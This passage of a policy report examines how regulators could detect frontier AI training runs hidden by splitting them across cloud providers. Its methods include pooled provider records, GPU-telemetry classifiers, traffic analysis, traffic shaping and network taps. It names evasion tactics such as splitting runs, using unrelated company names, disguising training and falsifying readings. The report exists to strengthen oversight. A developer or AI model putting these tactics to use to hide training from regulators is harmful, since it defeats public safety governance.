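A developer who wanted to hide a run would look for a provider that doesn't report, perhaps in a country that doesn't require it. Heim and colleagues expect customers and business to drift towards such countries if one country acts alone. Google both rents out chips and trains models on them. Heim and colleagues warn that when the provider and developer are the same firm or close partners, both gain from false reports, and they suggest outside scrutiny and a channel for whistleblowers. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, providers' records don't currently cover chips that developers keep on their own premises, and none of the EU, the United States and the UK has an independent technical way to check the figures that developers report.

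### Whose workloads to add up

Birch used its own name with all three providers. Algorithm 2 takes a single customer identity as its input, so if Birch had rented the chips through three companies with unrelated names, the central body would have run the algorithm once for each company, with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each time. No total would have reached the threshold. Someone has to establish that the three companies are connected before the algorithm can add up their work.

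The third assumption doesn't supply that. Seferis and Fist list the details that providers collect, such as names, billing addresses, card data and IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet), and conclude that providers essentially know which customer runs which workload. But a provider can know the account holder without knowing the beneficial owner. Heim and colleagues are more cautious, and recommend borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on who owns the client. The identifiers that would replace legal names must also refer to the owner and be the same at every provider, or the pooled records won't show which accounts have the same owner.

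Outsiders can discover a customer's activity even when the provider holds all the relevant records. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips remotely through Amazon's cloud. Reuters journalists found this out from Chinese procurement documents, so the key evidence came from the customer's side. The case concerned access to chips, not a split training run.

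The parallel part of Algorithm 2 might not need customers' names. If two workloads exchange large amounts of data for weeks, that is evidence that they are linked, whoever rented them, so a regulator could group workloads by traffic first and look for the owners afterwards. Kryś and colleagues think that data volumes and IP addresses might reveal a parallel run, but that detection will be hard unless providers share information, since each sees only its own end of the exchange.

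Heim and colleagues call it relatively straightforward to detect a run spread across a single provider's data centres, because the provider already has all the measurements in one place.

### Small jobs and the RAND study

In 2025, Moon and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, analyzed the problem using game theory, which studies how each side's best choice depends on what the other side does. They concluded that monitoring by FLOP thresholds alone leaves gaps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports their example of BLOOM, an open language model whose training took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. In theory, a developer could present the same training as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each.

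Algorithm 2 adds up only the workloads that Algorithm 1 passes to it, so it would share this weakness if total size were the only filter. The extra tests of speed and bandwidth are meant to catch some of the smaller pieces. The RAND study therefore supports Seferis and Fist's decision to measure more than FLOP, but it gives less reason to share their confidence in the result.

It also suggests other evidence that providers could use, such as the proportion of a chip's instructions that are multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. AI computation consists largely of these operations, so a high proportion suggests AI work. Electricity use is another signal. BLOOM's training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. A provider can easily meter that much, but it is hundreds of times too small to show up in Epoch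 AI's satellite catalogue.

The RAND study argues that know-your-customer (KYC) checks should not depend on compute thresholds at all, and should draw on measurements that reveal who the user is and what they intend. Other proposals start from a threshold. In one that the same survey describes, providers keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the legal limit, without looking at code or data. This works well for a single account that keeps growing, but badly for a customer who opens another account elsewhere, because the new account's count starts at zero.

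Following RAND's advice has a real drawback. Heim and colleagues deliberately confine close scrutiny to the few customers who use enormous amounts of computing, so that everyone else keeps their privacy and avoids the paperwork. But when a run is split into small parts, the customers running those parts also escape close scrutiny. A compromise would be to verify the identity of anyone who rents more than a modest number of AI chips, and take detailed measurements only for larger customers. The central body would then at least have names to match when it added up the totals.

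### How much data the workers exchange

Seferis and Fist say that Algorithm 2 is effective against parallel runs and fails only when the workers can train almost independently. Such workers exchange almost nothing, so the algorithm has no basis for adding them up.

In 2024, they thought this case was a remote possibility. The experiments they cite used models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on four servers with eight chips each, and reduced communication about 500-fold. They argue that even a 1,000-fold reduction would leave a large and noticeable amount of traffic for a frontier model, since a normal training run doesn't need to exchange data with the outside world.

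Birch's run can be used to check this. At 16 bits per parameter, one copy of its model is 400 gigabytes. If the run has 200,000 steps and the workers exchange a full set of gradients after each, every worker sends about 80 million gigabytes. Seferis and Fist would set D by multiplying the model's size by the number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude. If the regulator lowers it by three, D is 80,000 gigabytes. With a 500-fold reduction in traffic, each of Birch's workers would send 160,000 gigabytes, so the algorithm would detect them, but at only twice D. If the regulator lowered the result by only two orders of magnitude, D would be 800,000 gigabytes and the algorithm would miss them.

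Over 100 days, 80,000 gigabytes is an average of about 74 megabits per second. Many businesses send that much for backups or to serve their own users. That much traffic is suspicious only between two workloads that both look like training, so this test adds little unless the algorithm's other tests are right. Newer training methods also produce less traffic. Covenant-72B, a far larger model than any in those early experiments, was trained with infrequent, heavily compressed updates. To catch a run like that, a regulator would need a lower D and would get more false alarms.

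Seferis and Fist's second reason for confidence is that workers exchange updates at regular intervals, which produces a recognisable pattern. Kryś and colleagues doubt that the pattern will last, since developers can probably mask it. Masking wouldn't affect Algorithm 2 as written, which ignores timing and measures only how much data the workloads exchange, but it would remove a clue that an inspector might have used afterwards.

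The amount of computation is harder to reduce. Seferis and Fist note that each part of a frontier run would itself be a large job. Covenant's methods don't change that, though better training algorithms slowly do. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, and recommend that experts review the limits regularly. They expect that regulators will need chips that can prove what they have computed if workers do become nearly independent.

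### Are there still fewer than ten providers?

The first assumption matters because every provider in the pool has to report. Seferis and Fist say the precise number of providers is not significant. That is true for a handful more or less, but the number would matter if there were fifty providers in twenty countries.

Their figure refers to companies that could host an entire frontier run. Many more could host part of one. Each of Birch's workloads took fewer than 800 H100s, and cloud providers other than the American giants now make deals for far more chips than that. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that in December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. Even if those chips were no faster than the older H100s, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 13 days. Alibaba and ByteDance have also trained their latest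 language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Carnegie describes arrangements like these as neither clandestine nor illicit, and says that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's capacity on contracts of five to seven years.

Long contracts also make the records less informative. A provider that leases 15,000 chips to one customer for five years can calculate a computing total far above any threshold without learning whether the customer trained one large model, trained 50 small ones or ran a chatbot.

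Heim and colleagues argue that hiding a training run by splitting it across providers would be difficult. Each generation of leading models has needed roughly ten times as much computation as the one before. If a government sets its threshold just above the current generation, a developer hiding a next-generation run would have to cut it into more than ten parts, each with a different provider. Few providers have that much spare capacity, and the developer would have to persuade all of them to take part without anyone noticing.

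By that reasoning, a run the size of Grok 4's would have to be split across at least six providers to keep each part below California's threshold, and more than 50 to keep each part below Europe's. Birch would have needed only two. Pooled records from the ten largest providers would probably cover most of any frontier run. Catching runs just above the European threshold would also require reports from the mid-sized companies that rent out chips by the thousand, including those in Japan and Southeast Asia.

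## Recognising training from GPU sensor readings

Pooled records would be far more useful if each provider could tell a large training run from a popular chatbot. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, June 2026) describes an attempt to do this using sensors built into the chips. The results are good enough to narrow a search, but not to settle on their own whether a particular chip is training a model.

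### The readings and the classifier

Most AI work runs on GPUs, a type of chip originally designed for graphics. Nvidia's GPUs have built-in sensors that a provider can read through a standard software library. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings, recorded once a second: how busy the processor is, how busy the memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the data flowing into and out of the chip.

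Collecting these readings does not measurably slow the chip. A more detailed profiling tool, which other researchers have used to identify workloads, makes the same work take at least 13 times as long. The nine readings also contain none of the customer's code, data or model, so they fit Seferis and Fist's assumption that providers can measure a workload without looking inside it.

Rahman and Tajdari collected examples by running 162 workloads on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, for a total of 1,404 runs. In 867 runs they trained a model, from a small image classifier to a language model with 70 billion parameters. They disguised the training as something else in 421 of those 867 runs. Of the remaining runs, 352 were inference, which means running a finished model, and 185 either did unrelated work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, or left the chip idle.

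They then built a random forest, a standard statistical classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees (400 in this case). Each tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests on numbers such as the average power draw or how regularly the power rises and falls. The forest uses 166 such numbers, calculated from 30 seconds of readings at a time. The software builds each tree from a different random sample of the examples.

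### How accurate it was

The classifier labelled 98.2% of the 30-second windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of the windows in which a GPU was training (its recall) and 3.06% of those in which it was not (its false-positive rate). These windows came from runs excluded from the classifier's training data, but that data often included other runs of the same workload. Rahman and Tajdari therefore also tested it on whole categories that they had left out of its training data.

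| What was new to the classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| A run | 98.2% correct |
| An ordinary workload | 97.6% correct on average |
| A GPU model | at least 99.4% correct |
| A type of disguise | 95.2% detected on average |
| A type of disguise, on several GPUs at once | at least 99.6% detected |
| A disguise designed with knowledge of the classifier | 43% to 87% detected |

Accuracy on new GPU models depends on having varied examples to learn from. When a classifier was trained only on data from one consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-centre chips was often below 50%.

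Detection rates varied widely across the types of disguised training, falling below 90% for five of the 20. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. A monitoring body could therefore use the classifier to detect a new disguise, but only after discovering that disguise some other way.

The multi-GPU result is the most relevant to large runs, which need thousands of chips. GPUs that train a model together exchange data in characteristic patterns, which provide the classifier with more information than a single chip does.

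### Why training leaves a trace

The backward pass, which calculates the gradient, takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, which makes the prediction. Inference needs only the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running inference on it. Rahman and Tajdari argue that a developer can move this energy use around or train less, but can't eliminate it and still train the model.

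That argument is sound for a given amount of text, but a monitor doesn't know how much text a chip has processed. A chip serving chatbot users would use roughly as much energy as a chip in training if it processed three times as many words. Rahman and Tajdari found a similar overlap when they compared how much arithmetic different workloads do for each byte they fetch from memory. Of 286 non-training configurations, 101 fell within the range typical of training. The classifier therefore relies heavily on how the readings change over time.

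The clearest change is a brief dip in current at the end of each training step, when the chip adjusts the parameters. The current dips because the adjustment, which inference doesn't include, moves a lot of data but needs little arithmetic. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the dip with a probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models new to it.

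When many chips train one model, their steps also coincide. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3% of the power capacity spare, compared with about 21% for inference, because the training servers all peaked together.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a provider has 100,000 GPUs, of which 1,000 are training, and checks each GPU once. With a recall of 98.9%, the classifier flags 989 of the 1,000. With a false-positive rate of 3.06%, it also flags about 3,029 of the other 99,000. Only 989 of the 4,018 flags, about one in four, are correct.

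A much larger share of the classifier's flags were right in the study (97.4%), because about 62% of the runs there were training. When training is rarer among the chips being checked, a larger share of the flags are false alarms. The check would still be useful to this provider, because it would reduce the number of GPUs that need a closer look from 100,000 to about 4,000 and miss only 11 that are training.

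Rahman and Tajdari note that the classifier outputs a probability, so a provider can reduce false alarms by raising the probability required to flag a chip. The provider would then miss more training.

### Repeated readings and whole clusters

The provider should be able to reduce false flags by flagging only GPUs that the classifier labels as training in two consecutive windows. If errors were independent from one window to the next, this would leave about 978 correct flags and 93 false ones, so more than nine in ten would be right. Requiring three consecutive windows would leave 967 correct flags and about three false ones.

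The test produces about three false alarms every 90 seconds, so a provider that repeated it all day would get about 2,700. Continuous monitoring therefore needs evidence that builds up over hours or comes from many chips at once.

A provider can judge all of a customer's chips together. In the earlier example, the company Birch rented about 780 GPUs from each of three providers. If all the GPUs were training, the classifier would flag about 771 of each provider's 780 as training in any window. If they were doing something else and errors were independent, it would flag about 24, so a provider could easily tell the two cases apart.

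However, errors probably aren't independent, because they depend on the kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a published classifier by Gargiulo and Kulp on a GPU that was only processing prompts, the first stage of answering a chatbot query. The classifier labelled every window as training. A second version made this mistake in only 2.4% of windows, but missed some disguised training that the first had caught.

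That classifier would raise a false alarm every time it checked such a GPU. If all of Birch's 780 chips were processing prompts, it would flag every one. The provider could investigate once and record the explanation, but statistical analysis alone would not correct the error.

This also makes the 3.06% figure less certain. It is an average over the workloads that Rahman and Tajdari ran, which they acknowledge did not include chatbots serving many users at once or large data-processing jobs. Both are common in real data centres, so the rate there could be considerably higher or lower.

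Another way to combine evidence is to meter the power supply of a whole building. In ordinary training, the chips compute together and then exchange results, so the site's power rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. The program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

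They then accumulated the evidence over a day. Three of the 2,000 simulated sites with no large training run set off a false alarm. The program detected at least 87% of the runs that used the most effective disguises they tried.

All of this power data was simulated, and Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the program on a real data centre. The meter detects a rhythm that other work, such as running a finished model over a large batch of documents, can also produce. Their false-alarm rate for a full day also assumes that errors are independent, but a real building might have the same misleading background load for weeks, which would set off the alarm day after day.

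### Who controls the readings

A cloud customer controls its own software but not the machine it runs on, so the provider can take the readings itself. A company that trains on its own chips controls both the machines and the software that reports the readings, so it could send a regulator false ones, a problem that a better classifier can't solve.

Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that their method would need in this case, all of which depend on secure chip features. The monitoring program must get its readings by a route that the operator can't alter. The chip must sign the readings so that nobody can substitute ones from another time or job. The regulator must be able to confirm that the operator has not replaced the monitoring program.

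Rahman has proposed a follow-up project that would use sensors outside the chip, because flaws in Nvidia's software or the operating system could let someone falsify the internal readings. The funding request on Manifund, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, includes a thermal camera, microphones and magnetic sensors.

External sensors are harder to falsify but much harder to install. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that their probe requires physical access to the hardware and probably permanent on-site inspectors. That might be feasible under a treaty covering a few large data centres, but not for every company that rents out GPUs.

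Inspectors with that much access could also run a simpler test by checking whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. Kimpson recorded the current of one H200 while it was idle or running a small language model, and fitted a detector to those recordings alone. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in the declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, though the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time.

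An alarm from this detector means only that the work was undeclared. Non-AI computing set it off almost continuously, as did a run that performed the training computations but discarded every update, so the model never changed. Kimpson compares the alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to questions but does not prove a violation. The method also requires recordings of every permitted workload, made under supervision so that the operator can't tamper with them. A cloud provider with thousands of customers could hardly collect them all.

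### When neither the computer nor the chip can be trusted

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) assumes, more pessimistically, that the operator may have altered both the computer and the GPU, so no reading from either is reliable. The monitor sends the GPU a problem and times the answer. A chip that is busy with something else will take longer.

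They designed four such tests:

- **Search:** the GPU tries huge numbers of inputs until one meets a condition, which occupies many of its processing units and much of its memory.
- **Sequence:** the GPU does a chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the last, so extra processors can't shorten it.
- **Matrix multiplication:** the GPU multiplies large tables of numbers, using the same circuits that AI models rely on.
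- **Memory:** the GPU stores a large block of random data and has to answer questions about it at unpredictable times.

The memory test is the most practical because it barely slows the chip between questions, whereas the other tests run continuously, use extra power and slow down legitimate work. On an H100, the monitor stored 60 gigabytes of data. When the data had moved to the computer's main memory, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer, which is easy to measure. Running a 72-billion-parameter language model forced some of the data out of the GPU and produced a visible delay. But 60 gigabytes is three-quarters of a standard H100's memory, a large share to take from a paying customer.

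Monfared and colleagues tried the tests on an H100 and an older T4 while the chips ran language models of various sizes. Larger models generally caused longer delays. The researchers did not measure how often the tests give a wrong answer, so there are no figures to compare with the 98.9% and 3.06% above. The models were running inference, so the experiments show that the tests can detect a busy GPU, but not that they can identify training. The tests would be most useful for chips that are supposed to be off or idle, because any large workload on them is suspicious.

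### What a training label reveals about a split run

Splitting a run does little to hide its workers from sensors, because in low-communication training each worker trains alone most of the time, so its GPU readings should be much like those from any other training run. Servers in INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B typically had eight H100s or eight B200s, and Rahman and Tajdari tested single machines of both kinds.

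Rahman and Tajdari tested nothing larger, however. A worker in a run near a legal threshold would have hundreds or thousands of GPUs in many connected machines. They expect training to remain distinctive at that scale because it requires so much communication, but they have not shown this. They also tested only Nvidia chips, not Google's or Amazon's.

Sensors also can't help at a site that nobody has found. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100s. A privately owned site the size of one of Birch's workers would be less than a tenth as big.

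A classifier could correctly label most of the machines in INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run, as doing inference, even though their work was part of developing the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become harder to distinguish as they converge.

The label doesn't give the amount of computation either. For rented chips, billing records give an upper bound on it. For privately owned chips, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives a limit on hidden computation from a site's power use. The paper, which has the same authors as the data-centre study, describes this limit as weak against an operator who is trying to hide something. According to Kimpson, the limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can re-run the declared work.

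Two GPUs labelled as training may be working on the same model or on unrelated ones, and the readings don't show who is paying for the GPUs. Even with a perfect classifier, none of Birch's three providers would learn about the other two.

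## Watching and limiting network traffic between sites

The workers in a split run have to exchange updates, so the traffic between them is the most direct evidence that they belong together. An inspector who watches this traffic may learn which sites are cooperating, and a regulator could limit it to make a large split run too slow to be worthwhile. Watching is difficult because recent training methods produce so little traffic, and existing proposals for limiting traffic cover only sites that their owners have declared.

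### How much traffic a split run produces

The size of one update is

bytes per exchange = N × b / c,

where N is the number of parameters, b is the number of bytes each one takes up, and c is the compression factor. Dividing by the time between exchanges gives the average rate.

The figures that Lidin and colleagues published for Covenant-72B are enough to work this out. With 72.7 billion parameters and 146-fold compression, which implies 4 bytes per uncompressed parameter, one update was about

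72.7 × 10^9 × 4 / 146 ≈ 2 × 10^9 bytes,

or 2 gigabytes. A full round lasted 1,270 seconds, so each participant uploaded about 12.5 megabits per second on average. Downloads were much larger, because every participant needed everyone else's updates. The system merged about 17 updates in an average round, which comes to 34 gigabytes, or roughly 210 megabits per second.

These are order-of-magnitude estimates. At the connection speeds that Lidin and colleagues assumed, sending 2 gigabytes would take more than two minutes and receiving 34 gigabytes would take about nine. They report that the whole exchange took only 70 seconds, so either the real updates were smaller or the connections were faster.

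Even so, Covenant's average upload of 135 gigabytes a day, or about 12.5 megabits per second, is small. The average American connection can send 57 megabits per second and receive 310, according to Ookla figures cited in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives 100 gigabits per second as typical for a single link between a data centre and the outside world, which is 8,000 times Covenant's average upload. A business's daily off-site backup could also be as large as Covenant's upload.

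The traffic's pattern is more unusual than its volume, and few backups share it. A participant would send about 2 gigabytes, pause for 20 minutes and send about 2 gigabytes again, day and night. Covenant's training took roughly 6,190 rounds, so anyone who stayed for the whole run would have repeated this for about three months.

Traffic volumes are also falling as training methods improve. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the method behind Covenant-72B, compares several ways of training a 512-million-parameter model. Multiplying the size of each update by the number of exchanges gives about 2,500 gigabytes per worker for conventional training, 84 for DiLoCo and 2.8 for the new method. The model trained with the new method was almost as good as the conventionally trained one.

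### Identifying a model from encrypted traffic

More than 90% of web traffic is encrypted, according to *GETA* (2026), a paper on analysing such traffic. An observer can't read encrypted training updates but can see the size, timing and direction of the packets that carry them. In *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning*, Pekár, Plný and Hynek (2026) explain how to train classifiers on this information and warn that careless testing can make the classifiers look better than they are.

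Two studies have tried this on *federated learning*, in which each device trains a shared model on its own data and sends only an update to a server. The resulting traffic resembles that of a very small split run.

*Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could distinguish convolutional neural networks, which are common for images, from recurrent ones, which process sequences. Shuvo and Hossain ran a server and several simulated devices on a single PC. They trained three classifiers on 16 recordings of the traffic, some with web browsing in the background. One classifier labelled all 23 test recordings correctly, and the other two made one mistake each.

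The test is so small that a classifier with only 90% accuracy would get all 23 correct about once in 11 attempts. Shuvo and Hossain think their classifiers probably overfitted to the particular recordings.

The follow-up, *FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), was more realistic. It connected a small Nvidia computer, a Windows laptop and a MacBook to a server over private Wi-Fi. It trained custom convolutional networks, three well-known ones and five kinds of recurrent network on eight datasets. The eavesdropper was at the Wi-Fi access point, which carried all the traffic between the devices and the server.

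The classifier's F1 scores were 99% for convolutional networks and 98% for recurrent ones when its training data included the models, and about 91% and 88% when it did not. The F1 score combines the share of a classifier's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

Neither result transfers easily to a large run over the public internet. Neither study included a transformer, the type of network used in nearly all large language models. The convolutional networks trained on images and the recurrent ones on sequences, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise the task instead of the type of network. The observer could also see all of a device's traffic and separate it from that of other devices. *FLARE* worked best with four to seven minutes of traffic at a time, while a Covenant participant could go 20 minutes without sending an update.

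More importantly, both studies were designed to identify the type of model. An investigator of a split run needs to know whether two devices are training the same model, which neither study examined.

One idea from Shuvo and colleagues still applies. They expected different models to look different partly because an update takes 4 bytes per parameter, which is the formula above without compression. In principle, an observer could therefore estimate a model's size from the size of its updates. But a 2-gigabyte update could be a compressed one from a 72-billion-parameter model or an uncompressed one from a 500-million-parameter model, so an observer who doesn't know the compression factor could be wrong by a factor of more than 100.

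### Which sites are talking to each other

Traffic records are more promising as evidence that sites are linked. Network operators commonly record *flows*, which are streams of data between two addresses. A flow record gives the two addresses, the start time, the duration and the amount of data, but not the content. Unlike sensor readings, these records can show that two sites have exchanged 2 gigabytes every 21 minutes since March.

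Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, demonstrated how much these records can reveal inside a data centre. They were trying to diagnose slow training jobs on a commercial cloud platform, where the provider knew which machines each customer had rented but not which machines were working together. Their method has two steps:

1. Whenever two GPUs exchange data, put them in the same group.
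2. Merge groups that occupy exactly the same machines, because GPUs inside one machine can exchange data without using the network.

The method sorted 2,880 GPUs into 19 training jobs using one minute of records. The researchers confirmed the result with the customers, who belonged to the same company. The researchers could also reconstruct the timing of individual training steps to within 0.3%.

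This method works because GPUs in that cluster communicate over the network only with others in the same job, and do so at every step. Neither is true of a run split across the internet. An investigator who watched Covenant's participants for one randomly chosen minute would have only about a 10% chance of seeing any part of an exchange, so they would need records covering hours or days. Computers on the internet also communicate with many unrelated services. Covenant's updates were stored on Cloudflare, and a rule that grouped together everyone who used Cloudflare would put a large part of the internet into one training run.

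If participants exchange files through a popular company's storage service, their own internet providers would see only uploads to and downloads from that company. The storage company could see from its logs that the same 20 or so accounts kept downloading one another's files within minutes of their appearance. When a run uses a shared service, the service's operator probably has the best evidence that the participants are linked.

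Rahman judges that monitoring internet traffic would probably fail against a determined and technically capable developer, though more research is needed. Internet providers would have the hardest job because they would have to find a few training sites among millions of customers.

Cloud providers can start from a much shorter list. Suppose the three providers in the earlier example have each flagged Birch's GPUs as probably training. A central body could ask each provider which outside addresses those GPUs exchanged the most data with, and when. If the same addresses appeared on all three lists, or the exchanges kept happening at the same times, the body would have good reason to treat the three workloads as one run. Nobody would need to read the data or search the traffic of customers whose chips were doing something else.

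Activity at the same times at different sites is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because much automated work starts on the hour. Regular traffic between two training sites may also be innocent, such as when a company copies its training data from one to the other. Traffic can be used to link Birch's three workloads without identifying Birch as the company responsible for them.

### Capping traffic at declared sites

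A different approach lets data centres run existing models but restricts their networks so that they can't efficiently train much larger ones. Lucid Computing, a company that develops ways to verify how AI chips are used, proposed such a design in *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* in August 2026. The design is meant for use when countries or companies have agreed to slow down and want to check that nobody is secretly training the next generation of models.

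In this design, the operator divides its machines into *pods*, each just large enough to run a model of the permitted size. In the main example, a pod is a rack of 72 GPUs running a model with 6 trillion parameters, Lucid Computing's estimate of the size of a frontier model. A device at the edge of each pod limits the pod's outside traffic to 1 gigabit per second in each direction. A router sends each incoming request to a randomly chosen pod, and pods can't contact one another directly.

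The cap would hardly affect a chatbot. A fully occupied pod produces about 100,000 tokens per second, but as text this comes to only 1 or 2 megabytes per second. Incoming images take up more room, perhaps 60 megabytes per second at most, which is still well under the cap of 125.

For a model ten times larger, with 60 trillion parameters, the model and the extra numbers needed to train it would take up about 480 terabytes, far more than one pod can hold. Each DiLoCo worker needs a complete copy, so it would have to span many pods. The pods within each worker would need to communicate constantly, even if the workers rarely communicated with each other.

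Lucid Computing estimates that restricting traffic between pods would slow training by a factor of about 375. Without restrictions, each pod could process 12,000 tokens of training text per second. Under assumptions that favour the developer, the model occupies 16 pods. The intermediate results for each token have to cross between pods 30 times, 15 going forward and 15 coming back, at about 8 kilobytes each time, or about 250 kilobytes in total. But only one pod in 16 holds the part of the model that needs a given result, and the router selects pods at random, so the actual traffic is 16 times higher, or about 4 megabytes per token. At 125 megabytes per second, each pod could process only about 32 tokens per second.

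Lucid Computing estimates that the slowdown would be at least about 350 times, and more likely 1,000 to 10,000 times. Near that minimum, a run that would normally take 32,000 GPUs three months would take 720,000 GPUs about four years.

There are reasons to treat these numbers cautiously. Nobody has built the system or tried to defeat it, although Lucid Computing says it is working on a prototype. The company has a stake in the idea, and an AI research tool generated the appendix that contains the estimates. According to the appendix, the slowdown could fall to about 140 times if two unproven techniques worked. The slowdown also depends on the cap, and would be a tenth as large if the cap were raised to 10 gigabits per second.

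The protection is much weaker for smaller models. Under the same memory assumptions, a pod could hold everything needed to train a model with more than a trillion parameters, so Birch's 200-billion-parameter model would fit. Covenant's average traffic, upload and download combined, was also well below the cap. Lucid Computing does not claim to prevent training that fits inside one pod, though it expects the restrictions to make combining pods inefficient. At the speed it assumes, a single pod could reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 13 months with no outside traffic, so the design would not enforce that threshold. It could still support a treaty against models far beyond the present frontier.

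Operators would also have to reorganise their work. A model could no longer search the web or run code from inside its pod. Other machines would have to do this and send the result in a new request, which might go to a different pod. Engineers could not debug or fine-tune models inside the pods in the usual way. Inspectors would need cameras, spot checks and sealed equipment to make sure no pod had a second connection.

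### Network taps with recomputation

Instead of restricting traffic, inspectors could record it in a form they can't read and check samples later. The design by Cankaya and colleagues works like this:

1. A device called a tap sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world.
2. The tap calculates a hash of the passing data. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data, and it doesn't reveal what the data was.
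3. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility.
5. The facility repeats the work that supposedly produced the data and compares the results. This step is the *recomputation*.

Taps at the edge of a data centre suit split runs particularly well, because every model update sent between sites has to pass through them. An operator who claimed to be answering chatbot questions would have to show that a chatbot produced the data that left the building, and a model update would fail that test.

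The inspector doesn't need to check much. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If one record in 1,000 is false, an inspector who makes 3,200 checks has a 96% chance of finding a false one, however much traffic there is. If a hidden worker uploaded at Covenant's average rate from a data centre with 100 of Lucid Computing's pods, all producing text, its updates would make up about 1% of the outgoing data, and 3,200 checks would almost certainly find some of them.

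Recomputation is the weak point because GPUs don't always produce exactly the same output twice. The facility therefore has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits per second this way. That is three times Covenant's average upload, so the leak matters for low-communication training. The researchers think more exact recomputation could prevent most of it, and note that DeepSeek has published software that makes a large model's outputs repeatable.

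The facility is a political problem as well as a technical one, because both sides would have to trust it with companies' models and their users' conversations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this "a tall order". Cankaya and colleagues avoid a similar problem with the tap by splitting the light in the optical cables, so each side can check what the device sends without trusting the other's chips. They have not built the device, but expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team.

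Lucid Computing accepts that taps with recomputation could give stronger guarantees, and presents its own design as a first stage that countries could introduce sooner.

| | Traffic shaping | Taps with recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on a hidden run | Slows it down | Exposes it afterwards |
| Size of model covered | Much larger than the permitted size | Any size |
| Access to models and user data | None | Inside a secure facility |
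| Burden on the operator | Reorganising machines and software | Storing traffic and making outputs repeatable |
| Main technical doubt | Whether the estimated slowdown is right | Whether outputs can be repeated exactly |

Shaping seems better if a government needs a measure in place quickly and cares only about models far larger than today's. Only recomputation would help with a run of Birch's size.

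Both approaches depend on inspectors knowing where the data centre is and being allowed inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists network taps among the ways to check what known data centres are doing, and treats finding hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips as a separate goal. A split run could take place partly in declared data centres and partly elsewhere. Taps at the declared sites might catch updates going to an unknown address, which would at least give investigators somewhere to look.

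## A treaty register of small chip clusters

A register of chip clusters would give inspectors the list of sites they need before they can use taps or sensors. The most detailed plan for one is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and favour halting frontier AI development, possibly for decades, because they think AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. This aim explains why their draft would cover clusters thousands of times smaller than those covered by the one US rule that tried something similar.

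### The limits on training

The United States and China would lead the treaty, and other countries would join them. Its rules for a new model depend on the total computation used to train it:

- **Up to 10^22 FLOP:** developers need no approval.
- **From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP:** the developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing before it starts.
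- **Above 10^24 FLOP:** the treaty bans the run. For further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10^23.

The ban starts at a tenth of the European threshold. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B would have needed approval, and Birch's run would be 12 times the limit.

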